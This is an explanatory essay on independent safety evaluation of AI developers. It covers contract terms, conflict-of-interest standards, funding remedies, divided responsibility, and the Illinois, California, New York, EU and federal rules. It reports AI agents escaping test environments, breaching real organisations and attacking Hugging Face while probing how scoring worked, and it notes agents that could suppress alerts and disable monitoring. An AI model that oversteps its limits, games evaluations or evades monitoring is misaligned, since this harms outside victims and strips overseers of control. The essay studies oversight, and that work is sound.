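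In September 2026 Amodei said that outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". Days later, OpenAI said that they should have "editorial independence". But two people familiar with the contract negotiations told Reuters that, as late as October 5, Anthropic and OpenAI both wanted strict editorial control over what evaluators could publish, because the companies feared losing trade secrets. By October 8, Anthropic's position with some evaluators seemed to have changed.

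Anthropic replied that this account didn't accurately describe all of its discussions. It said evaluators it had worked with before would control their methods, their conclusions and what they publish. It reserved the right to comment on and approve reports by new firms while the two sides got to know each other. OpenAI said it was not seeking to approve whole reports. Its standard practice was to redact confidential information, and evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

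Anthropic's reply therefore partly confirms the story. If Anthropic treats Faculty as a new firm, it can approve the reports of an evaluator it pays and does other business with. Marc Warner, Faculty's chief executive, told Reuters that evaluators are useful only if people can trust what they report. Anthropic could help build that trust by publishing the date when its right of approval ends.

OpenAI's position sounds better, but much depends on what counts as confidential. Nearly everything that embedded evaluators learn is non-public, so if a developer can remove any of it, an evaluator may have full control over its conclusion but be unable to publish the evidence for it. The open letter would allow redactions only for a limited time, and only to protect intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security or public safety.

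OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before evaluators publish them, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). Security researchers commonly give companies this time because publishing an unfixed flaw can help attackers. They usually also set a deadline, so that a company can't keep delaying publication by repairing the flaw slowly.

The companies have also discussed barring evaluators embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time, according to Reuters. This would help protect secrets, but it would make each evaluator more dependent on a single company and prevent it from comparing two developers' safeguards.

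### The terms at OpenAI

Apollo Research and Transluce have published some of the terms of their pilots at OpenAI. The table draws on the passages from Apollo that Mowshowitz quotes and on Transluce's announcement. Dashes mark points that these passages don't cover.

| | Apollo Research | Transluce |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of staff | – | OpenAI must approve each embedded person, and can screen for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest |
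| Redactions | OpenAI may ask to remove confidential information, including evidence, but not just because a finding is unfavourable | OpenAI sees the report first and may ask to remove intellectual property and other non-public information |
| Information from employees | Apollo needs a formal attestation from OpenAI or independent evidence before publishing it | – |
| Models that only OpenAI uses | – | Transluce can't publish results about them |
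| What the evaluator can say about the limits | How redactions affect its conclusions, and whether OpenAI declined an attestation | Which requests for access OpenAI refused, and whether redactions meaningfully affected its conclusions |
| Unredacted findings | – | Go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board |

Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that her team switches the monitor off during long experiments. Apollo can publish this if OpenAI formally confirms it, or if Apollo finds the gap in the logs itself. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how that limits its conclusions. Requiring confirmation prevents Apollo from publishing a rumour as fact, but it also lets OpenAI hold back a true statement that Apollo can't otherwise prove.

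The rule on unreleased models could hide more from the public. If the internal model in Transluce's pilot deceived its users and the released ones didn't, Transluce's public report could cover only the released ones. That would be a serious omission, since most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on a research model that OpenAI didn't plan to release. The board committee, which has authority over management, would still receive the finding.

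Screening staff for security is sensible, because they will handle valuable secrets. Having OpenAI screen them for conflicts of interest is more awkward, because it might see a former employee who has criticised it as conflicted. Transluce can reduce this risk by telling the committee whom OpenAI rejects and why. Transluce already has the right to raise disagreements with OpenAI's executives and the committee, and to go directly to the committee if that doesn't resolve them.

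Both organisations can tell readers how the terms limited their work, which Apollo calls "meta-transparency". Researchers at Nightingale think the limits on access could prevent Apollo from reaching a definitive finding, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). If that happens, Apollo can at least say the question is still open, so readers won't mistake a lack of evidence for a clean result.

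### What AEF-1 requires, and what it misses

Transluce will document its conditions using AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum that includes a checklist for evaluators to complete. Bak-Coleman (2026) reviews the standard's independence clauses in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* and finds gaps in each.

| Clause | What it requires | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| 2.2 | The developer under evaluation has no organisational or financial control over the evaluator | Control by one of that developer's competitors |
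| 2.4 | The evaluator clearly discloses potential conflicts of interest | Conflicts for which the checklist has no specific question, such as shares that a sister owns |
| 2.4(3) | The evaluator discloses ownership stakes, including any that a competitor holds | Disclosure alone doesn't disqualify anyone |
| 2.4(5) | The evaluator states whether its staff on the project also work for the developer or a direct competitor | Pending job offers, recent jobs and past consulting |

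Goodfire, one of OpenAI's four assessors, is an example of how the clauses on control and ownership apply. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025. If Anthropic still holds that stake, clause 2.4(3) would require Goodfire to disclose it in an assessment of OpenAI, but clause 2.2 would not rule Goodfire out. According to a report by The Information that Mowshowitz cites, OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and Goodfire turned it down. Nothing public suggests that either company controls Goodfire, but readers would want to know about both connections.

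The question about current employment is too narrow. When METR assessed the pace of Anthropic's research in November 2026, one of its evaluators was talking to Anthropic about a job, but METR accurately answered "No" to the question about simultaneous employment. Bak-Coleman cites METR's own disclosures for this, so METR did tell readers about the talks, though no specific question required it to. Separately, a researcher who had left OpenAI for METR worked on a report that covered OpenAI, and the report's AEF-1 checklist didn't mention his earlier job.

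Other fields have stricter conflict-of-interest rules. The scientific journal *PNAS* considers competing interests that arose in the 48 months before an author submits a paper. For the American Heart Association and the American College of Cardiology, relevant interests include ties to a company whose product competes with one under review. An expert with such a tie can join the discussion but can't vote on the recommendations it affects.

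AEF-1 could easily add a 48-month period and a question about job talks. The general duty in clause 2.4 arguably covers both already, but people answer specific questions more reliably than general ones. Bak-Coleman also points out that the standard can't stop a developer from using future access to influence a current evaluation. Disclosure won't solve that problem, because nearly every evaluator would have to disclose the same thing.

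### Comparing the remedies

Each of the remedies that people propose deals with some forms of influence and leaves others in place.

| Remedy | What it reduces | What it leaves in place |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled fund that chooses and pays evaluators | Dependence on one developer's fees | Developers' control over access and publication; their power to stop contributing |
| Compulsory levy | The threat to stop contributing | Developers' control over access and publication |
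| Random assignment | Shopping for a lenient evaluator; fear of losing the next contract | Narrow scope; too few evaluators |
| Repeated checks on a random sample | Careless or false reports | Honest disagreement over matters of judgement |
| Cooling-off period before a new job | The hope of a job next month | The hope of a job later |
| Disclosure of refused requests | Hidden limits on an evaluation | The limits themselves |

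Koivula and Tlaie have the most detailed plan for a pooled fund. Each AI company would contribute a fixed share of its investment in general-purpose AI, perhaps 0.05% of its capital spending. Koivula and Tlaie estimated this at about $10 million to $50 million per company at 2025 spending levels. Brundage and colleagues put the cost of a moderate-assurance audit at $1 million or more, so even $10 million could pay for several. An independent nonprofit would run the fund, which would choose and pay the evaluators.

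Letting the fund choose the evaluator matters more than having it hold the money. If Anthropic paid into a fund and told it to hire Accenture, Accenture would still have reason to please Anthropic. Koivula and Tlaie suggest that the Frontier Model Forum start the fund. The Forum has already pooled money for safety research, but its members are the companies under evaluation, so it should have no say in appointments.

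A voluntary fund can also lose contributors who dislike a report. A levy would prevent this, but it needs a law. Until then, developers could commit money several years ahead and give up the right to withdraw it.

Full random assignment is impractical while so few evaluators exist, but a fund could approve three or four organisations for each kind of claim and pick one at random. The developer could object to the choice only for a reason the fund accepted. Gujarat's regulator decided in 2015 to assign environmental auditors at random, so the method can be adopted outside an experiment.

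Random re-checks could start sooner, because they need fewer people. A second team might repeat one in ten of the tests behind an evaluator's report, without telling the evaluator beforehand which ones. The developer would have to keep the tested version of the model and its logs. Otherwise, if the results differed, the second team couldn't tell whether the original result was false or the model had changed.

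A one-year cooling-off period before evaluators could join a company they had assessed would weaken the temptation to please that company, but a four-year period might drive people away from a field that already struggles to hire. A look-back rule can cover a longer period if it requires only disclosure, because disclosure doesn't stop anyone from working. Koivula and Tlaie also want to replace an evaluator after a set period with the same company. That would limit cosy relationships, but the new evaluator would have to learn the company's systems from scratch, and experience in Gujarat suggests that rotation achieves little when the client still picks the replacement.

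Disclosing a conflict of interest can backfire. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Cain, Loewenstein and Moore asked people to estimate the value of coins in a jar with help from advisers who had seen it more closely. Some advisers earned more when the estimate was too high. When they had to disclose this, they exaggerated more, and the people they advised didn't discount the advice enough to make up for it.

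A list of refused requests is more useful to readers because it shows what the evaluator didn't see. If Transluce reports that it asked for an internal agent's logs and OpenAI refused, readers will know that no independent evaluator checked that agent, and a board member or journalist can ask why. Every developer could let evaluators publish such a list under its next contract, without waiting for a fund or a law.

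## Who answers when safety work is divided

Suppose an AI agent escapes from a test and damages a hospital's records. A contractor built the test, the developer supplied the model, an outside evaluator had reviewed the monitoring, and a board committee had read the evaluator's report. When the hospital asks who will explain what happened and pay for the damage, each can truthfully say that someone else could have prevented it.

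When safety work is divided, more people can say what went wrong, but each of them can also blame more of the others. Which effect is stronger depends mostly on whether someone stays responsible for the result no matter how many others helped, and whether people who know about a problem can safely tell someone with the power to act.

### The problem of many hands

The American political theorist Dennis Thompson called this the problem of many hands in a 1980 article about the moral responsibility of public officials. So many officials contribute to a government's decisions, he argued, that it is hard even in principle to say who is responsible for the results. He rejected the two usual answers, which are to blame whoever is at the top or to blame the whole organisation. The person at the top may have had no way of knowing about the mistake, and blaming the whole organisation gives no individual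 a reason to act differently next time.

Thompson preferred to ask of each person separately whether something they did or failed to do contributed to the harm, whether they knew or should have known what might happen, and whether they were free to act differently. Several people can be responsible by this standard, and finding one of them doesn't excuse the others.

He also examined common excuses that officials make. People who say that someone else would have done the same thing still did it. Advisers can share responsibility for a decision they didn't take, if they could foresee where their advice would lead. Ignorance excuses only people who had no duty to find out.

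In the hospital example, the contractor might say that it followed the developer's instructions, and the developer might say that it hired experts. The evaluator might say that it only gave advice, and the committee might say that it knew only what others told it. All four claims may be true, but each party would still have to answer for its own part. The committee, for instance, would have to explain why it didn't ask whether anyone had checked the contractor's test.

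### Delegating a task and keeping the responsibility

When a developer hires a firm to build a sealed test, the firm becomes responsible for building it competently. The developer is still responsible for choosing the firm, telling it what the model can do, checking that the test is sealed, and deciding to run a dangerous model in it.

The developer transfers its responsibility only if its own duties end. Its contract with the testing firm can't end its duties to the hospital, because the hospital never agreed to the contract. The contract can settle only which of the two companies ultimately bears the cost.

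The law is less strict than this in ordinary cases. Someone who hires an independent contractor usually isn't liable for the contractor's carelessness, because the contractor controls how it does the work. Courts make an exception for "non-delegable duties". Despite the name, people can delegate the work these duties involve, but they remain liable if the contractor does it badly.

In *Maloney v. Rath*, a 1968 California Supreme Court case, for example, a car's brakes failed and it hit another car. A mechanic had overhauled the brakes badly about three months earlier, and the owner had no reason to suspect this. The court held the owner liable anyway, because a car owner can't delegate the duty to maintain the brakes to a mechanic. The owner could then try to recover the money from the mechanic. Holding the owner liable is fair to the people in the other car, who had no say in who repaired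 the brakes, whereas the owner could choose a mechanic who was competent and able to pay.

Victims of an AI test are in much the same position as the people in the other car. But the court relied partly on the risk of death or serious injury from bad brakes, and a model that breaks into a company's computers mostly threatens data and money. A judge would have to decide whether that risk justifies the same rule. Even without that rule, a developer could be liable for its own carelessness, for example if it never checked that the test was sealed.

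### Hacking tests that reached real companies

A real case arose in 2026. ITPro reported that Irregular, a firm that developers hire to test their models' hacking skills, was the source of "misconfigurations" that led to incidents involving Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI. Anthropic disclosed its cases on July 30. According to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026), Anthropic's models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations dating back to April.

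Naming Irregular helps identify who set up the tests badly, but not who should have noticed the problem. A contractor can see the test environment, and the developer can usually see what its model is doing because the model normally runs on the developer's servers. Either might have spotted that a test had reached the open internet, but each might have assumed the other was watching. The public heard about the earliest of Anthropic's tests more than two months after the end of April.

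Several companies mentioned Irregular in their statements about incidents, according to ITPro. This meant the firm's other clients could check their own tests, but it was also convenient for the developers, since a contractor's mistake sounds less damaging than a failure to supervise. To accept responsibility fully, a developer would also have to say who was meant to confirm that the test was sealed, who was monitoring it, who discovered the breach and when, who told the victims, and who will pay for the damage.

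Some of these questions are easier to answer for the attack on Hugging Face, which came from OpenAI's research environment. OpenAI later admitted it hadn't monitored its agents in ways its own researchers considered important, according to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026). OpenAI says it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it days later, though OpenAI should have been the one to tell Hugging Face. OpenAI called the attack a "warning shot" and promised stronger safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI* (2026).

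Plaintiffs have so far concentrated on developers. Four nonprofits, including the consumer group Public Citizen, sued in November over incidents in which AI agents allegedly acted without human control. In one, an agent allegedly sent a false report to the Philadelphia police. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) lists seven defendants, all entities belonging to Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX, and no testing contractors. The nonprofits may think that developers are responsible for whatever their models do, or they may have chosen the companies that a court order would affect most.

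### The employees who talk to evaluators

Outside evaluators depend on the developer's employees to tell them what to look for. When METR and Redwood Research investigated the Hugging Face attack, their main technical contact at OpenAI was Tomek Korbak. About a week before October 8, 2026, OpenAI dismissed him and two colleagues, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang.

Korbak says OpenAI told him he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. "[T]alking to METR was my job," he wrote in a post reproduced in *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (The Indian Express, 2026). He believes the real reason was his months of warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning.

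Balesni, who had also worked on the Hugging Face investigation, says OpenAI told him it no longer trusted him because he was speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He took this as an accusation that he had leaked the company's intellectual property, which he denies. Wang said the reason in her case was that she had accessed an executive's email, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). She said she had once needed that access for her work and couldn't get the IT department to remove it afterwards.

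OpenAI says a thorough investigation found violations of clear policies on handling sensitive information. It told NPR that the three had broken its policies more than once and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group. It publicly described a "significant breach of trust" and said it has never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. It gave no further details, saying it generally keeps employment matters private.

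Outsiders can't tell from these statements which account is right, and METR declined to comment. OpenAI's statement that the mishandling "went beyond" work with the outside group suggests that this work was part of the case. The company may have had good grounds, since an employee can tell an evaluator more than the job requires. But colleagues who don't know what the three did wrong will probably tell evaluators much less than the rules allow.

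In a letter to OpenAI, the three said that their former colleagues were already afraid to speak. No independent evidence shows how widespread the fear is. Evaluators may not notice it, because they can't count the remarks employees withhold.

The letter also illustrates the problem of many hands. The three addressed it to OpenAI's board members, Safety and Security Committee, Safety Advisory Group and Mission Advisory Council, according to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. Unnamed "research leaders" replied publicly. They agreed that preserving the ability to monitor models was important and said OpenAI remained committed to outside assessors. An employee couldn't tell from this exchange which of these people would protect her if she spoke to METR.

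### California's case against OpenAI

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group on November 16, 2026. No court has ruled on any of the state's allegations.

The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed dangerous models without adequate safeguards and monitoring, and that it ignored or missed signs in the weeks before the Hugging Face attack that agents had escaped their test environment. The Attorney General's office says the company broke its own policies while assuring the public that it strictly controlled its experiments. According to an AI-assisted summary in Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026), one of those policies was the Preparedness Framework, which calls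 for continuous monitoring.

California claims that OpenAI broke the state's Unfair Competition Law, partly by making misleading statements about safety, and that OpenAI's testing is a public nuisance, meaning that it affects a whole community or a considerable number of people. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026), the state wants the court to order changes and make OpenAI give up any profits from misconduct. It also wants a penalty of $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If the court counted 80 incidents as one violation each, the two defendants would owe 80 × 2 × $2,500 = $400,000. The court could count violations differently and reach a much larger sum, but for a company of OpenAI's size, an order to change how it tests models would probably matter more.

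The state uses outside assessments as evidence. To show that the danger continues, it cites attacks that OpenAI and "third parties" have identified since July. According to Headwaters Wire, the state's figures for the number of agents involved in the Hugging Face attack also match those METR and Redwood reported in August.

OpenAI has used outside assessment as a defence, though so far only in the press. Its spokesman, Drew Pusateri, listed publishing independent reports among the company's responses to the attack, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). If OpenAI uses the same defence in court, the METR and Redwood report may help it show that it took the incident seriously afterwards, but the report can't show that its safeguards were adequate beforehand, because the investigators had agreed not to cover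 that question.

OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. California says that is more than OpenAI had disclosed publicly and more than outside researchers had discovered. IBTimes UK points out that these are the company's own reports, not confirmed cyberattacks. Still, officials with legal powers learned of more incidents than evaluators working by invitation had found.

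Bonta's office says OpenAI refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. The company allegedly answered the state's subpoenas with public material, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively and will continue to do so.

Other developers might conclude from this case that they should look for fewer problems, since California relies partly on OpenAI's own disclosures. In October, for example, OpenAI disclosed that internal agents could suppress alerts and disable monitoring. Pusateri says the state appears to be singling out OpenAI over a challenge that every major developer has identified. Charnock and colleagues expect developers to worry that embedded evaluators will uncover improper conduct that exposes them to legal risk.

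Developers would be unwise to draw that lesson. Bonta said in September that his office was also examining Anthropic, according to TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures*, and his complaint accuses OpenAI of withholding information as well as having incidents. A developer that avoids looking for problems may still hear about them from a victim, as OpenAI did, and would then have to explain why it hadn't looked.

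### The path of one bad finding

Suppose an embedded evaluator discovers that a developer's monitor ignores all agents in tests that a contractor runs. The finding can help prevent the next escape only if it reaches someone able and willing to fix the monitor.

The evaluator would normally first tell an engineer, who might fix the monitor that afternoon. But a busy engineer might reply that the contractor is responsible for watching its own tests, while the contractor might think the developer is responsible. If the engineer lacks the time or authority to make the change, her manager is the person to question about the delay.

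Next, the finding goes to an executive, who might postpone the fix until after a launch. Charnock and colleagues want a named senior employee to be accountable for the response. They also want the developer to publish which recommendations it intends to adopt, with a plan and regular progress reports. If the monitor still ignored those agents six months later, the board would know which employee to ask about it.

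A written warning also makes it harder for an executive to claim ignorance. The Florida Attorney General has sued Sam Altman as well as OpenAI over harm that ChatGPT allegedly caused, accusing them of disregarding repeated warnings from experts inside and outside the company. If a court accepts that argument, an executive who receives an alarming report will have a personal reason to act on it.

The evaluator may be able to go around the executive, as Transluce can at OpenAI by approaching the board's Safety and Security Committee. But directors might accept management's assurance that a fix is under way and never check. They would then have to answer to the company's owners, and possibly to a court.

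A regulator may never hear about the finding. Transluce's announcement mentions no duty to tell a government body. Without such a duty, officials have to know enough to ask about the finding. They can then subpoena the developer or the evaluator, and a confidentiality clause generally doesn't excuse anyone from answering a valid subpoena. An employee can also go to officials directly, and Bonta's office has invited anyone with relevant information to do so.

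| Who has the finding | How it could stop there | Who could have to answer |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluator | The evaluator softens it, or the contract prevents publication | The evaluator, to its readers; the developer, for the contract |
| Engineer | The engineer treats it as the contractor's problem | The engineer's manager, to executives |
| Executive | The executive postpones the fix | The executive, to the board and perhaps a court |
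| Board committee | Directors don't check that the fix works | Directors, to owners and perhaps a court |
| Regulator | Officials lack the power or staff to act, or choose not to | Officials, to legislators |

Each additional step makes the finding more likely to get lost. In a hypothetical case where the engineer, the executive and the committee would each report an unfixed problem to the next level 80% of the time, it would reach the regulator about 51% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). If the evaluator could go straight to the committee, that would rise to 80%. A direct route to the board is therefore worth having even when most managers are honest.

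### More witnesses and more excuses

A single company is easier for a victim to sue than a group of organisations, which is an argument for keeping safety work in-house. But it doesn't follow that any particular person inside the company is responsible. In 2025, a second head of OpenAI's Preparedness team, which dealt with catastrophic risks, left the post less than a year after the first. OpenAI had by then spread the work over several teams and put governance under its Safety Advisory Group, whose leaders serve one-year terms, according to the newsletter Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*. With terms that short, one leader could receive a warning and another could be in charge when the accident happened.

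Outsiders have already provided useful evidence. On August 4, a letter from several states' attorneys general, published by the Iowa Attorney General (2026), described the Hugging Face attack as an attempt to steal an answer key. Three weeks later, METR and Redwood reported that the agents were mainly trying to find out how the scoring worked. This matters for prevention because locking away the answers wouldn't have removed that reason for the attack. According to CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026), METR has also told Congress that many frontier developers rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor the models they test, or on written instructions to restrain them.

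Evaluators are accountable too. If a developer relies on an evaluator's report that a monitor works, a careless evaluation contributes to any harm that follows. But the evaluator saw only what the developer let it see and could not fix anything, so it should answer for whether it used sound methods and described their limits honestly. Making evaluators pay for all the damage would suit developers and could drive people out of a field that already has too few.

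So far, dividing safety work has produced more witnesses than successful attempts to shift blame. Developers could blame a contractor's misconfigurations, but the two lawsuits filed in November name only developers. California's lawsuit reserves places for up to 100 more defendants, so the state could still add contractors or individual executives. The bigger danger is that a developer can limit what witnesses say. OpenAI decides which employees may talk to evaluators and can ask evaluators to remove confidential evidence from their reports. If California's account is right, OpenAI has also withheld from the state most of what it knows about the 80 incidents.

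## Rules that fit different mixes of internal and external work

Rules need to fit the way a developer divides safety work between its own staff and outsiders. A ban on paying auditors by results has no effect at a developer that never hires an auditor. A right for employees to take concerns to the board may help at a company that does nearly all its own checking, but it won't stop a developer and its contractor from each assuming that the other is monitoring a dangerous test.

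### Five mixes and how they fail

When a developer's own staff do almost all the checking, managers who want to launch tend not to pass bad news on. The board therefore needs internal auditors who report to it, as in the three lines model, and it should read their full findings. The executive in charge should respond in writing to any serious finding before the launch.

When a developer uses contractors, the danger is that neither company takes responsibility where their work meets, as may have happened in the hacking tests that reached real organisations. The developer can keep choosing and paying its contractors, because they are helping with its own safety work. But before a dangerous test starts, a named executive should confirm in writing who is monitoring it and who can stop it. The contractor's full report should go to internal audit as well as to the team that hired the contractor.

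An auditor that the developer hires may be lenient or accept narrow questions, and the Gujarat experiment suggests that someone else should appoint the auditor. Until a fund or regulator can do that, legislators could at least discourage developers from dropping strict auditors by requiring disclosure. A US public company must disclose within four business days that its financial auditor has left, and must report recent disagreements between them. Under a similar rule, an AI developer couldn't quietly replace an auditor that had criticised its monitor.

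Embedded outsiders depend on the developer for access every day, and sometimes for resources too. OpenAI provided, for free, the computing credits that METR used in the Hugging Face investigation, according to a news item in the California State Senate's *California is deciding who may verify AI*. A fund could pay for such resources instead. Access should also run for a fixed term, so that a developer has to give the board and the public its reasons for ending it early. Individual evaluators should move on before they start to think like colleagues. The US nuclear regulator limits resident inspectors to seven years at one site.

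Public inspectors can demand evidence, but they may find a problem and fail to act, as the supervisors of Silicon Valley Bank did. A 1991 US law tries to prevent this by requiring regulators to take increasingly severe steps as a bank's capital falls below set levels. Within 90 days of the bank reaching the lowest level, the regulator must normally close it or record why another course would be better. Few measures of AI safety are as clear as a bank's capital, but the share of agent activity that a developer monitors might be clear enough. If that share fell below 90%, for example, the developer could have 30 days to restore it. If it failed to, the regulator would have to order the unmonitored agents to stop or publish its reasons for not doing so.

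The table suggests rules for each mix. The deadlines are proposals, and some repairs would take longer than the response.

| Mix | Typical failure | Who appoints the checkers | Who pays | Who sees the full report | Who must respond, and by when |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Almost all internal | Managers sit on bad news | Board | Developer, from a budget the board sets | Board | Named executive, before launch |
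| Internal with contractors | Each side assumes the other is watching | Developer | Developer | Hiring team and internal audit | Named executive, who stops an unsafe test the same day |
| Internal with hired auditors | Leniency or a narrow scope | Fund or regulator; until then, the board | Developer, through the fund where one exists | Board and regulator | Chief executive, within 30 days |
| Internal with embedded outsiders | Dependence on continued access | Fund, from a list of approved organisations | Fund, including computing costs | Board committee and regulator | Named executive, within 30 days, or at once for an urgent flaw |
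| Internal with public inspectors | Officials find problems and don't act | Regulator | Taxpayers or a levy on developers | Regulator and board | Developer, by a date the regulator sets; regulator, within 30 days of a missed date |

### Illinois requires an annual audit

Illinois is the first US state to make AI developers hire outside auditors. Governor JB Pritzker signed the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, or SB 315, on July 6, 2026, after the state senate passed it 52 to 5 and the house 110 to 0 (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026). The audit rule applies to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train a model using more than 10²⁶ calculations. It starts on January 1, 2028, which gives auditors about a year and a half to build expertise (MultiState, *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*).

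From that date, each of these companies must publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must describe the company's approach to ten topics, including outside assessment, the security of model weights, and the risk that models used internally will get around oversight. The annual audit checks whether the company has complied with these duties and the Act's disclosure rules.

The developer chooses and pays the auditor. The fee can't depend on the findings, and neither company may have a "financial interest" in the other. The Act doesn't define that phrase, so a court might have to decide whether it rules out a consultancy that earns money by helping clients use the developer's models. Auditors can see everything they reasonably need, including unredacted versions of published documents, though the developer may make them read the material on site and limit their notes.

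The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. Officials can ask for access to the report, but the developer may still redact trade secrets and other sensitive material. The auditor must also assess whether senior staff have enough power to carry out the company's safety duties. Few public evaluations of AI developers have covered this. The Act sets no deadline for fixing the problems the auditor finds, and it doesn't require the auditor to report to the board.

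A developer that breaks its own framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million for the first violation and up to $3 million for each later one, which only the attorney general can seek. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, $1 million is 0.2% of a year's sales. Brundage and colleagues estimated that a moderate-assurance audit would cost $1 million or more, so a developer might pay no more for skipping its first audit than for having one, though the bad publicity would probably hurt it more than the penalty.

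The Act also protects safety staff who report catastrophic risks or violations to officials, a manager, or a colleague with authority to investigate. It doesn't list outside auditors among these recipients. After OpenAI's dismissals in the autumn, an engineer in Illinois might reasonably ask whether she can safely answer an auditor's questions. Legislators could settle this by adding auditors to the list.

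### California regulates the auditors

On September 9, 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed two bills on independent AI audits, neither of which requires developers to hire an auditor. CIO Dive describes the bills as a framework for outside evaluation.

The final text in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) gives a state agency until January 1, 2028, to set out how auditors can qualify as "independent verification organizations". These organisations may accept a market-rate fee from the company they assess if it doesn't depend on the result. Every year they must report their methods and any relevant changes in their funding to the state, but they don't have to report their findings about particular developers. The agency must write procedures for suspending or removing an organisation for reasons such as a conflict of interest or poor security.

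The companion law, described in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), will require anyone who sells or conducts certain AI audits to register with the state from January 1, 2029. Registered auditors can't assess systems they designed or operated, so a contractor that built a developer's agent monitor couldn't later audit it. Individual auditors also can't seek or discuss a job with a company while they are auditing it. If METR's November review of Anthropic had been such an audit, the evaluator who was talking to Anthropic about a job would have had to end the talks or leave the project. Legislators dropped an earlier provision that would have barred auditors from joining the company for 12 months afterwards.

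AB 1405 does more to make auditors disclose the limits of their work than to create consequences for companies. The auditor's report must describe anything within its scope that the auditor didn't assess and any important gaps in access. But the report goes to the company, which doesn't have to publish it or send it to the state. An auditor that breaks the rules can lose its registration, but the law sets no penalty for a company that receives a terrible report.

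Both laws apply mainly to audits of the controls that a company uses to comply with state law. An earlier version of SB 813 would have covered audits of whether an AI system itself met minimum safety, reliability or security requirements. The final wording is easier to apply, but it makes the audits more like the paperwork checks that Michael Power criticised.

### New York and Europe

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, resembles California's 2025 frontier AI law. Both require large developers to publish and follow safety frameworks. According to the law firm DLA Piper (2026), they differ from the Illinois Act mainly in not requiring audits. New York's attorney general can sue developers under the RAISE Act. Private citizens can't sue under either the RAISE Act or the Illinois Act, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, although the Illinois Act leaves people's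 other legal rights unchanged.

The safety chapter of the EU's code of practice deals more directly with testing. Developers sign the code voluntarily, as a way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Appendix 3.5, quoted by Charnock and colleagues, commits them to "ensure that adequately qualified independent external evaluators conduct model evaluations", in addition to the developers' own tests. This commitment applies to models that could pose large-scale risks.

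One of the two exceptions is that a developer doesn't need outside evaluators for a particular risk if its new model is at least as safe on that risk as a suitable reference model. This avoids repeating expensive tests on small upgrades. But the developer makes the comparison, so if its staff wrongly conclude that the new model is no more dangerous, there may be nobody outside in a position to correct them.

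The other exception applies when a developer has looked early enough for qualified evaluators and still can't appoint any. It must then allow for the added uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. The code needs this exception because so few evaluators are available, but a developer that would rather avoid outside testing has little reason to search hard. A regulator could ask the developer to list the organisations it approached, the terms it offered and their reasons for declining.

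Under the code, a developer that gets a bad test result has to reconsider whether the risk is acceptable and what safeguards it needs, using largely its own criteria. The result doesn't by itself bring a fine. The European Commission can intervene if it thinks the developer has broken the AI Act, and can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

### The White House Accord and the FRONTIER Act

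On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to the Associated Press, the accord covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. Together these could be a sensible combination of checks, but the accord is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court. If an auditor found a serious problem, the company would still decide what to do about it, perhaps under pressure from the White House or its customers.

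The proposed FRONTIER Act would go further than any of the state laws. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced it in the House of Representatives on July 23 with Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, and four other members. The House sent it to two committees that day, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) listed no further action as of September 9. If Congress doesn't pass the bill before its term ends on January 3, 2027, the sponsors will have to introduce it again.

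The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would have the Commerce Department set minimum requirements for safety frameworks and would require every large developer to hire a third party each year to audit whether it followed its own framework. Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending on AI development over three years would also need a licensed verifier to assess whether their frameworks, governance, monitoring and safeguards were adequate.

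The bill would also hold verifiers to account in an unusual way. The department would have to revoke a verifier's licence if the models it had verified turned out to lack acceptable safeguards. The verifier could keep its licence if it had reported the weakness and recommended an adequate fix that the developer failed to make. This would give verifiers a strong reason to put the weaknesses they find in writing. They might also protect themselves by listing every weakness they could imagine, which would make the serious ones harder to find.

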